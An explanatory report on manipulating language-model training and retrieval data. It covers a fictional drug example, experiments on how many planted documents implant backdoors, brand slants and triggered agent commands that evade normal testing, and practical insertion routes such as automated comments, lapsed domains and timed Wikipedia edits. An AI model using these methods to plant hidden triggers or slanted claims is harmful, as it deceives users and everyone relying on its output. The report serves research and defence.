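# Manipulated training data and the integrity of AI-generated content: risks for users and for public information

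## What does it mean to manipulate training data, and what counts as integrity?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write from very large collections of existing text, called training data, most of which comes from the web. They now run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the summaries at the top of search results, and many tools for writing and programming. Manipulating training data, usually called data poisoning, means planting or altering some of this text so that the finished model writes something it otherwise would not. This does not require breaking into anything, because developers gather much of their training data from pages that other people control.

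Someone can also influence a chatbot without tampering with its training, by planting a web page that the chatbot finds when it searches for an answer. News stories and specialists often call both methods poisoning, although they happen at different times and have different remedies.

### From web page to answer

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

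Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of the model's weights. The developer runs the model over text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. Nobody marks which sentences are true. If a hospital's web page and a reader's comment both pass the developer's filters, training uses them to adjust the weights in the same way, and the weights keep no record of which page caused which change.

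Training data is selected by software because there is too much of it for people to check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 60,000 years to read it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence: a crawler copies web pages, an extraction tool removes menus and other text outside the main content, and filters discard duplicates, text in the wrong language and text that scores badly for quality. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open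 training set, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

A pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a good one, using far less data than pretraining but of far higher quality. In the version Vassilev and colleagues describe, the developer first trains the model on example answers to sample requests. People then compare pairs of its outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce text that the second scores highly.

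The last stage begins when a user types a question. The provider's software puts a hidden set of instructions, the system prompt, before the question. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages or documents that match the question, add the text to the prompt, and generate an answer from it. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, but a retrieved page can still strongly shape the answer because the model receives the instructions, question and page as one stream of text.

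AI companies use separate crawlers to collect pages for training and for search. OpenAI runs GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, and a site owner can allow one and block the other. Anthropic has a similar pair, plus a third program that fetches pages when they are needed to answer a user's question. But if a site allows both OpenAI crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one planted page can reach users through both training and search.

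### Who can interfere

The web is the route open to the most attackers. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can do no more than an ordinary visitor or site owner: post comments, publish pages and automate the work. This attacker cannot see the developer's code or data and does not know which pages the crawler will copy, so any influence depends on chance. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on the security of advanced models, call this a "spray and pray" operation.

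Data suppliers are closer to the model. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses rather than text. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, so that the developer downloads the attacker's text from an address it has reason to trust. The people who write and rate sample answers for post-training are also suppliers, and there can be a great many of them.

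Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning post-training data generally takes inside access, because most of that data is private. They add that insiders have a better chance of success, since someone who can read the filtering code can write text that passes it. They also think it likely that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web text, but they offer no measurement. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes pretraining, which anyone on the web can reach, from the later stages, which outsiders cannot. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge an exception. Chatbots invite users to rate answers, and if a developer trains on those ratings, a group of users could coax out slanted answers and reward them with a thumbs-up.

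Finally, someone can alter a finished model and pass it on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone may download, change and republish them. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for malicious changes of this kind. They note that some backdoors in republished models persist even after the people who download the models train them further.

### One false claim, several routes

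Suppose a fictional blood-pressure tablet called Talvorin damages the kidneys of people who take it with ibuprofen. The false claim is that the two are safe together.

Someone who profits from sales of Talvorin writes several hundred short questions and answers making this claim and posts them under health articles across the web. Some of them get through the filters and into the next training set. From then on, a user who asks that model about Talvorin and ibuprofen may well read that the combination is safe. This is untriggered poisoning: it changes the model's ordinary answers on a subject, with no special wording needed. The poison rate is the planted share of the training text, and it matters what one counts. Three hundred short comments on pages of their own make up a larger share of a collection's documents than of its tokens. (The absolute number may matter more than either, since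 about 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in experiments.)

Untriggered poisoning is risky for the attacker because a pharmacist who asks the obvious question may see the wrong answer and report it. But a direct question can also miss the manipulation. The model might give the correct warning when asked about combining Talvorin and ibuprofen, yet still list ibuprofen when drafting a pain-relief plan for a patient on Talvorin. The audit gap is the difference between what a direct question reveals about a manipulated fact and what the model does when it uses that fact.

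A backdoor hides the claim more thoroughly because the planted texts tie it to a trigger, a cue such as the name of a particular chain of clinics. The model warns everybody against ibuprofen, including the developer's testers, unless the prompt contains the chain's name, in which case it answers that the combination is safe. Vassilev and colleagues use a further category, targeted poisoning, for attacks that change a model's behaviour on particular queries. Their example also relies on a trigger word, so it is clearer to classify attacks by whether they need a special cue.

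Retrieval manipulation changes what a chatbot finds when it searches, while the model itself stays the same. The seller publishes a page stating that doctors recommend ibuprofen for people on Talvorin, with a title close to what patients type. A chatbot searches, finds the page and repeats the claim. With search turned off, the same model may give the right answer from its training. The method works best in a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a few planted pages dominate, and a newly approved tablet could easily be one. Retrieval manipulation is related to prompt injection, but the planted page only has to contain a claim for the model to repeat, whereas in prompt injection it contains commands for the model to follow.

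An attacker can target both training and retrieval. LLM grooming, for example, means publishing large amounts of text meant for language models to absorb through either route.

### Integrity and accuracy

Information security has long worked with a triad of aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne apply it to AI. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and an attacker who knocks a data centre offline breaches availability. Planting a backdoor breaches integrity, which they define as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They argue that the market looks after availability, because outages cost money at once, and that confidentiality has begun to get attention, while integrity has had too little. (Their remedies run from government-led attack exercises to voluntary security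 standards.)

Their definition concerns the system, including its weights, its training data, and the machines it runs on. Read strictly, it excludes the seller's single web page, which modifies none of these but does the same harm to someone reading the answer. Content integrity therefore concerns the output, and it holds when nobody has covertly shaped what the model writes without the authority to do so. Vassilev and colleagues also count any attack that makes a system produce output aligned with the attacker's objective as an integrity violation, including attacks through web pages that the model reads while answering.

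Integrity in this sense differs from accuracy. A model that has seen almost nothing about Talvorin may fill the gap with what is true of most tablets and call the combination safe, an unprompted error often called a hallucination. The model may also call it safe because patients who took both drugs without trouble wrote about it online far more often than patients who fell ill, which is unintended bias. Both answers are wrong and dangerous, but neither involves a breach of integrity. Conversely, if the maker of Talvorin secretly plants thousands of true sentences about its benefits so that chatbots recommend it ahead of equally good rivals, the answer lacks integrity even though every sentence the user reads may be correct.

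In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguishes a narrow sense of integrity, protection against tampering, from a broad one, in which data must be correct from collection to deletion and honest mistakes also count as failures. The broad sense suits an engineer who has to keep a system reliable whatever causes the problem. The narrow sense is more useful for studying manipulation because an opponent, unlike an error, responds to being corrected. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their subject.

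The difficult word in the definition is "authority". A developer has it and uses it openly in post-training and in the system prompt. A campaigner who argues for a drug under their own name on their own site has no authority over any model, but is not acting covertly, and the web would be useless as training material if every opinion on it counted as an attack. Cases between these are harder. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a chief executive who secretly trains a model to serve personal ends, and who may have every formal permission to change the weights. Their phrase "secret or unauthorized" clearly covers this case. A definition based on authority covers it only if authority to run a company does not include authority to deceive its customers, which seems a reasonable position.

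### Why the route matters

Early in 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent twenty minutes writing an article for a personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The article ranked Germain first and cited a championship that does not exist. Germain told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google and ChatGPT were repeating its claims within 24 hours. Claude did not repeat them. Schneier quoted the story in a blog post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), and commented that all it takes to poison training data is to create a website.

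The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through search. Chatbots sometimes search the live web instead of answering from memory, as eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains in its account of the test. Germain also added a line to the page saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. An edit that affects answers so soon has almost certainly come through search. The stunt was retrieval manipulation, so it is weak evidence about what anyone can do to training data.

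The twenty minutes also bear on who is likely to attack. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and leave financially motivated groups off their main list because, they say, corrupting an advanced model takes a lot of skill for little money. That may be right about training, but it does not apply to retrieval, where an attacker needs only one web page and a seller of tablets has an obvious reason to write it.

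The difference in repair is even larger than the difference in cost. A provider that discovers a bad source can block it from its search system, and the next answer will no longer draw on that page. Doing this within the same day is realistic. OpenAI tells site owners that its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in their crawler settings, although that figure is for sites opting out, not for a provider blocking a hostile site. The attacker can open another site, so the provider has to keep blocking new ones. Google has updated its spam policy to name attempts to manipulate AI answers, and describes the update as a clarification of existing rules.

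None of this helps once a model has learned the claim. When a site blocks Anthropic's training crawler, the block covers only the site's future material. What the model has already learned stays in its weights, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing it may mean retraining from scratch. Developers would prefer machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to cancel the influence of chosen texts. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term, reports that when Pawelczyk and colleagues tried such methods on poisoned models, the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, even when given every planted sample.

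A real developer would rarely find all the manipulated data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80% of it. Retraining has the same problem, because a developer who finds and deletes 200 of the 300 Talvorin comments would still train the new model, at great expense, on the other 100.

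### Who relies on the output

A downstream user is anyone who relies on a model's output without having trained the model. The simplest example is a person who types a question into a chatbot, whom Sadeddine and colleagues call the end user. Many professionals are also downstream users. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and they focus on analysts, programmers and policymakers whose work is then passed to others. Businesses also build products on models they did not make, such as a pharmacy chain's help desk. European law calls these businesses downstream providers. They inherit whatever is in the model's weights, usually without being able to see the training data.

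The largest group affected by manipulated training data may be people who never open a chatbot. A patient might read a leaflet about ibuprofen that a pharmacist drafted with a chatbot, or install an app containing code that a model wrote. The patient cannot ask where a claim in the leaflet came from, and may not know that a model helped produce the leaflet or the app.

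## How much planted text does it take to change what a model writes?

Whether a leaflet like that one carries a planted claim depends partly on how much text an attacker has to plant. Experiments published since 2025 show that for some simple behaviours set off by a trigger, the number of planted documents matters and their share of the training data hardly does. Researchers used to measure the share, which made large models look safe because even a small share of a huge collection is a lot of text. For slanted opinions and false facts, the evidence is thinner and some of it conflicts.

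### Why a few documents can matter

Suppose the words "Talvorin and ibuprofen together are" occur N times in the training text, and that "safe" follows them m times and "dangerous" the rest of the time. If the model gives "safe" the probability p, the total error that pretraining works to reduce on these passages is

−m log p − (N − m) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = m/N, which does not depend on the rest of the collection. If 300 planted comments call the combination safe and 20 honest pages warn against it, the best value of p is 300/320, or 94%, whether the model trains on a billion other pages or a trillion. For an old drug with 30,000 honest warnings, 300 planted comments would bring p to only 1%.

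A backdoor is the extreme case. The attacker chooses a trigger that occurs nowhere else, so every passage containing it is planted (m = N) and pushes the weights the same way. The push is also strong at first because its size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the passage, and p starts low.

In actual training, all passages share the same weights, so training on other subjects can slowly erase an association even if nothing contradicts it directly. Still, researchers rely on the principle when they design experiments. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let the owner of a dataset detect that somebody had trained a model on it. They picked a secret prompt unlike ordinary text so that other training data would not interfere with it. Planted text amounting to less than 0.005% of tokens taught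 models with up to 1.4 billion weights the matching response, although that response appeared nowhere in the training text. When texts do conflict, earlier studies cited in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggest that models follow the more frequent claim or the sources that look more trustworthy.

### From a share to a number

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to track the effects of planted text from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were planted text. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with example answers and then with pairs of better and worse answers.

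Each model was trained to show one of four behaviours. Some learned to write gibberish when a trigger appeared, and after post-training they still did so for up to 100% of prompts. Others learned to repeat the contents of their prompt, which can expose private instructions. This behaviour also survived post-training, and the models with more than a billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive post-training. Models trained to comply were no less safe than clean ones afterwards, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

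The remaining behaviour needed no trigger. The planted dialogues favoured one product over a rival, such as HP printers over Epson, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. After post-training, the models still tended to give the planted answers to questions that the researchers had held back from training. Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of planted text only for the gibberish, which persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens, so that figure does not apply to the planted product preferences or factual errors.

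Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment could not show whether the effect depends on the share of planted tokens or their number. An attacker targeting a commercial developer's collection of 11 trillion tokens would have to plant 11 billion tokens if the effect depends on the share, but still only 100 million if it depends on the number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the training text by holding the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, and some of the smaller models trained on half or double that.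 They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each training set. Each planted document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. They again aimed to produce a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are less probable. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

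The share this represents is easy to work out. A planted document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The planted documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data, compared with about one in 29,000 (0.0035%) for the 600-million-weight model. If the share decided the outcome, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

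In further tests, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of planted examples the model had trained on. Packing many planted examples into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. They also fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, and found that a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference. Their fitted formula for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 total examples raises the number of planted examples needed by only three or four.

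### What the 250 documents did not show

Other writers often restate this result as a general rule about poisoning. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists as a key finding that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data, and only then mentions that the evidence comes from backdoors.

Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, the switch to German and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests. All three behaviours needed a trigger, and none was a false belief. They say that they explored a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviours may need more data. Training data also contains true text that contradicts a false belief about a well-known subject, but nothing that contradicts a made-up trigger.

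They also did not show that their backdoors would reach users. They did not put the gibberish models through realistic post-training. When they trained Pythia with the German switch on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English, the switch's success rate fell close to zero. The figure of 250 documents therefore describes models fresh from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues produced gibberish that survived post-training, but this took a million tokens of planted text, more than twice as many as 250 of these documents contain.

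Experiments suggest that making a model believe a false fact takes more planted text than the gibberish backdoor did, and that the amount is harder to predict. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 40 false facts. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Going from 100 to 500 documents added only 0.04, and even 500, twice the number that had made the gibberish backdoor work, left the model far from reliable belief.

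Slocum and colleagues had more success with Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion weights. For each false fact, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing a world in which the fact was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. That was their standard dose, and fewer documents might have been enough. Plausible falsehoods affected the model's reasoning on related subjects, while claims that contradict basic science, such as a new law of gravity, held up less well under questioning. But these were all fine-tuning experiments, in which the planted text came after ordinary pretraining and in concentrated form, so the doses do not apply directly to documents scattered across the web.

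Damage to a model's general quality follows another pattern. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. In simple theory, the damage should grow with ε², because a little bad text shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the lowest point of the error curve, error rises with the square of the shift. The measured damage instead grew as a non-integer power of ε, and that power changed with model size and length of training. No single share of bad text is therefore harmless for every model. The result does not settle whether the number of corrupted tokens or their share matters, since the two rise together in a training set of fixed size.

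### A preference for one brand

Graf and colleagues came closer to what a seller or a propagandist would want by planting an opinion that needed no trigger. They used three pairs of rivals, Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side, planted 40 in the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights, and planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of their training tokens. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

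Graf and colleagues scored each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A neutral model favours each about half the time. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, at the 0.1% rate, pretraining raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5%, and post-training reduced this 19.0-point shift to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, post-training reduced a similar shift less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

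Graf and colleagues held the share of planted text fixed as the models grew, so larger models received more of it. Multiplying each share by the size of the training set, about 40 tokens per model weight, gives the number of planted tokens, which makes it possible to compare absolute amounts.

| Model size (weights) | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (approx.) | Shift before post-training (points) | Shift after post-training (points) |
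|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, similar numbers of planted tokens produced similar shifts, even when their shares of the training data differed tenfold. The match was sometimes loose, though, as 600,000 tokens shifted a model with 150 million weights by 16.0 points, well above the shift that 520,000 tokens produced in the largest model. Overall, the number of planted tokens predicts the slant better than their share does, up to a ceiling of about 20 points. This fits the explanation that planted text competes with other text on the same subject, since the clean models scored close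 to 50% and the planted text had little to override. A claim that Everest is lower than Mont Blanc would compete with much more contrary text.

After post-training, the amount of planted text mattered much less. In the largest model, planting 100 times as much text increased the remaining shift from 2.3 points to only 2.6. An attacker who wants to slant a finished chatbot may find it harder to make the effect survive post-training than to plant enough text.

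The wording of the planted text also made some difference. Most of the figures above come from passages written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed the user and assistant labels, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points in pretraining, but after post-training it scored 0.3 points below the clean model, so effectively no slant remained.

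### A triggered action that grew with size

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a contrary result. The models were agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer as well as writing text. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted, and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training.

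Each test prompt was run 32 times and counted as a success if at least one answer contained the command. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the finished agent with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. The command appeared in 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of individual answers, respectively. Without a trigger, the finished agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks, so normal testing would not have detected the planted behavior.

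These figures are averages over three training runs, and the runs varied a good deal. At 1.7 billion weights, the success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A rare string that the attacker has to insert was a much weaker trigger. It succeeded 10.5% of the time at 4 billion weights, though its success rate also rose with model size.

The experiment also suggests that 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor. In five single runs with that number, covering all three model sizes, the finished agents never produced the command. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% for the one with 1.7 billion and 0.8% for the one with 4 billion. These were also single runs, on training sets of different sizes, so chance may explain much of the variation. Even so, the results show no sign that a fixed number of documents reliably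 plants an action that survives post-training.

The evidence only partly settles whether the effect of planted text depends on the number of planted documents or their share of the training data. Before post-training, the number needed to produce simple triggered behaviours is close to fixed, and number also seems to be the better guide for opinions that little other text contradicts. For false facts that the rest of the training data contradicts, the amount of opposing text should matter too, but no experiment described here varied that amount during pretraining. What survives post-training does not closely follow either number or share.

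### Why one effect faded and the other grew

The presence of a trigger does not fully explain which planted behaviours survive post-training. The harmful compliance planted by Zhang and colleagues and the German switch planted by Souly and colleagues both had triggers, yet post-training removed both behaviours. The product preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues had no trigger and survived in models of up to 7 billion weights. A trigger may still help a behaviour survive, because clean post-training text does not contain the trigger and so does not train the model to ignore it. Thousands of ordinary answers, by contrast, may adjust the same weights that produce a comparison of car makers.

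The two behaviours that vanished also have in common that post-training worked directly against them. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and post-training in the German test taught it to answer in English. Nothing in post-training worked against the gibberish in this way. A planted behaviour may therefore persist, with or without a trigger, if nothing in post-training contradicts it. The point about competing text in pretraining would then apply to the later stages too. This explanation fits the brand results less well, because general chat and safety examples do not obviously contradict a preference for Citroen.

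The planted text also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short passages of roughly 50 tokens for each pair of rivals, which works out at about 26,000 repetitions of each passage at the 0.1% rate in the largest model. The text planted in the agents was far more varied. Slocum and colleagues found that, in fine-tuning, varied documents were a main reason a false fact carried over to new situations. A larger model may be able to memorise repeated passages without applying them more widely, but this is a guess. In the agent experiment, changing the style of the planted text while keeping the same trigger and dose cut success at 4 billion weights from 92.7% to 3.2%. This shows that style matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety because both styles were varied.

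The experiments' different size ranges explain less than they might seem to. The largest brand model had 1.3 billion weights and the smallest agent had 0.6 billion, so the two experiments overlap only between those sizes. Most of the fading took place below that overlap. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, the surviving slant at the 0.1% rate rose from 0.9 to 2.6 points, although differences this small may be noise. These results don't show whether the slant would stay near zero or return at 4 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues, who tested larger models, saw no clear relation between size and the strength of planted preferences.

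The models in the agent experiment also differed in how much they trained relative to their size. All three trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The brand models all trained on about 40 tokens per weight. Part of the apparent effect of size could come from these differences in training.

Counting an attack as successful if it works in at least one of 32 answers makes the agents look more compromised than a single request would, especially the small ones. But the rise with size is just as clear in single answers, so the scoring did not create the trend. The brand experiment could not have used the same method, because even a clean model would probably favour either brand at least once in 32 tries. Its probability scores detect slight leanings, but they do not measure how often a chatbot would recommend the planted brand.

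The content of post-training and the form of the planted text look like the strongest explanations, but existing experiments cannot separate them. Separating them would require comparing a slant and a triggered action planted in the same models, with equally varied text, the same dose and identical post-training.

### What is unknown about frontier models

None of these pretraining experiments comes near the scale of the most capable commercial models. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. A collection of 11 trillion tokens is more than 40 times larger, and 250 of their planted documents would make up about 0.000004% of it. The flat trend up to 13 billion weights is a reason to take such a small dose seriously, but the trend was not measured on a collection that large.

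Larger models could be easier or harder to poison. They learn from fewer examples, which should help an attacker. But they also train on much more clean text after a planted document, and Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened the German switch. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that frontier models will be at least as vulnerable as the models it tested, but says this could not be tested. It also notes that many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text. The effect of that stage on planted behaviours is unknown.

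All these experiments also put the planted text directly into the training data, bypassing any filters a real attacker would have to get past. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers could learn more by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and checking which remain at the end.

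## Can an outsider get planted text into a real training set?

Outside the laboratory, planted text has to survive crawling, extraction and filtering before a model can train on it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found a page of machine-made nonsense, published to waste AI crawlers' time, in the open training set FineWeb. The parts of FineWeb they searched could have contained 36 such pages, but they found only that one. Most planted text seems to be lost before training, and how much survives depends heavily on which dataset builder's filters it goes through.

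### Expired domains and timed edits

Early researchers on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could alter it and described two ways to do so.

One way to plant content is to buy lapsed domains that a training set lists and replace what they host. Large collections of captioned images are vulnerable because they usually supply only captions and web addresses, not the images themselves, and some of the domains lapse when their owners stop paying. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. On the day COYO-700M came out in 2022, an attacker could already have taken over 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because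 compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains to see whether anybody still downloaded these datasets. They served only error messages and counted the visitors. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

The other method targets Wikipedia. Developers who want its text generally download a snapshot, which the Wikimedia Foundation makes on a published schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits and corrections that an attacker could have planted false edits in 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was higher, at 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which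 makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits, and they expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep any real attack well below these figures.

They also checked two of the image sets for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison them, and found none.

The publishers of six of the image sets have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. Users who check the hashes can discard swapped pictures, but they also lose many harmless ones, because websites routinely resize and re-save their images. In one set of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Three large sets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

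Wikipedia's snapshots have come out once a month instead of twice since January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). This halves the number of chances each year to get a false edit into a snapshot, but doesn't by itself make any of them harder to use. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service for companies, offers a live stream of every change, so a developer who updates from the stream would receive the correction soon after the false edit.

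Wikipedia matters less to an attacker than it once did, at least in English. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Graf and colleagues put its share of the Dolma 3 training set at 0.067% of documents. Nearly all the rest comes from the wider web, where volunteers don't monitor every page.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, an older training set, fully restricted AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. Someone who plants text for models has no reason to block crawlers, so newer training sets may contain less text from careful sources to offset planted text.

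### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's web page would end up in training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

To measure them, they took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and looked for comment sections. They then replaced existing comments with short planted questions and answers, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3. The result was

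0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The last factor combines three filters. If an attacker tried 100,000 pages from the crawl, the losses would look like this:

| Step | Share that gets through | Planted pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The extraction tool keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
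| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

Dividing 250, the number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, by this probability gives the number of attempts an attacker would need:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Most of those attempts fail because more than 96% of pages have nowhere to comment. About 4% of posted comments (0.719 × 0.055) reach the training set, so planting 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 of them. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily post that many.

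Other details in their data suggest the task is harder than this. Only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try about 820,000. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words (roughly 50 tokens), while the documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens. If the backdoor depends on the amount of planted text and not on the number of documents, matching the amount they planted would take about 8,400 comments in the training set and more than six million attempts.

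The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, because the researchers did not want to post falsehoods on real sites. They confirmed on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, that a posted comment shows up in the text a crawler collects. But a real site may reject a comment or delete it before a crawler arrives, so the 3.4% is better read as an upper limit on the pages open to attack.

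Once a planted comment is on the page, the filters hardly distinguish it from an honest one. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. The filters score a whole page, so a false claim about Talvorin has a better chance of passing if it is posted under a well-written health article. If the article is poor, the filters remove the claim along with it.

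The English-language filter removes more than half of the pages that reach it, but it does not protect models trained in other languages. Graf and colleagues warn that those models may be easier targets because their training sets are smaller, so the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text.

### Why advertisements fail

Anyone can pay to have advertising text shown on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs a script that auctions the space, and Common Crawl's software saves pages without running scripts.

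Some other crawlers do run them, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held a frame from another company's site, whose contents do not become part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, and when the researchers checked it, none came from an advertiser. It consisted of Google's suggested search topics and stray pieces of code. (They did not test sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.)

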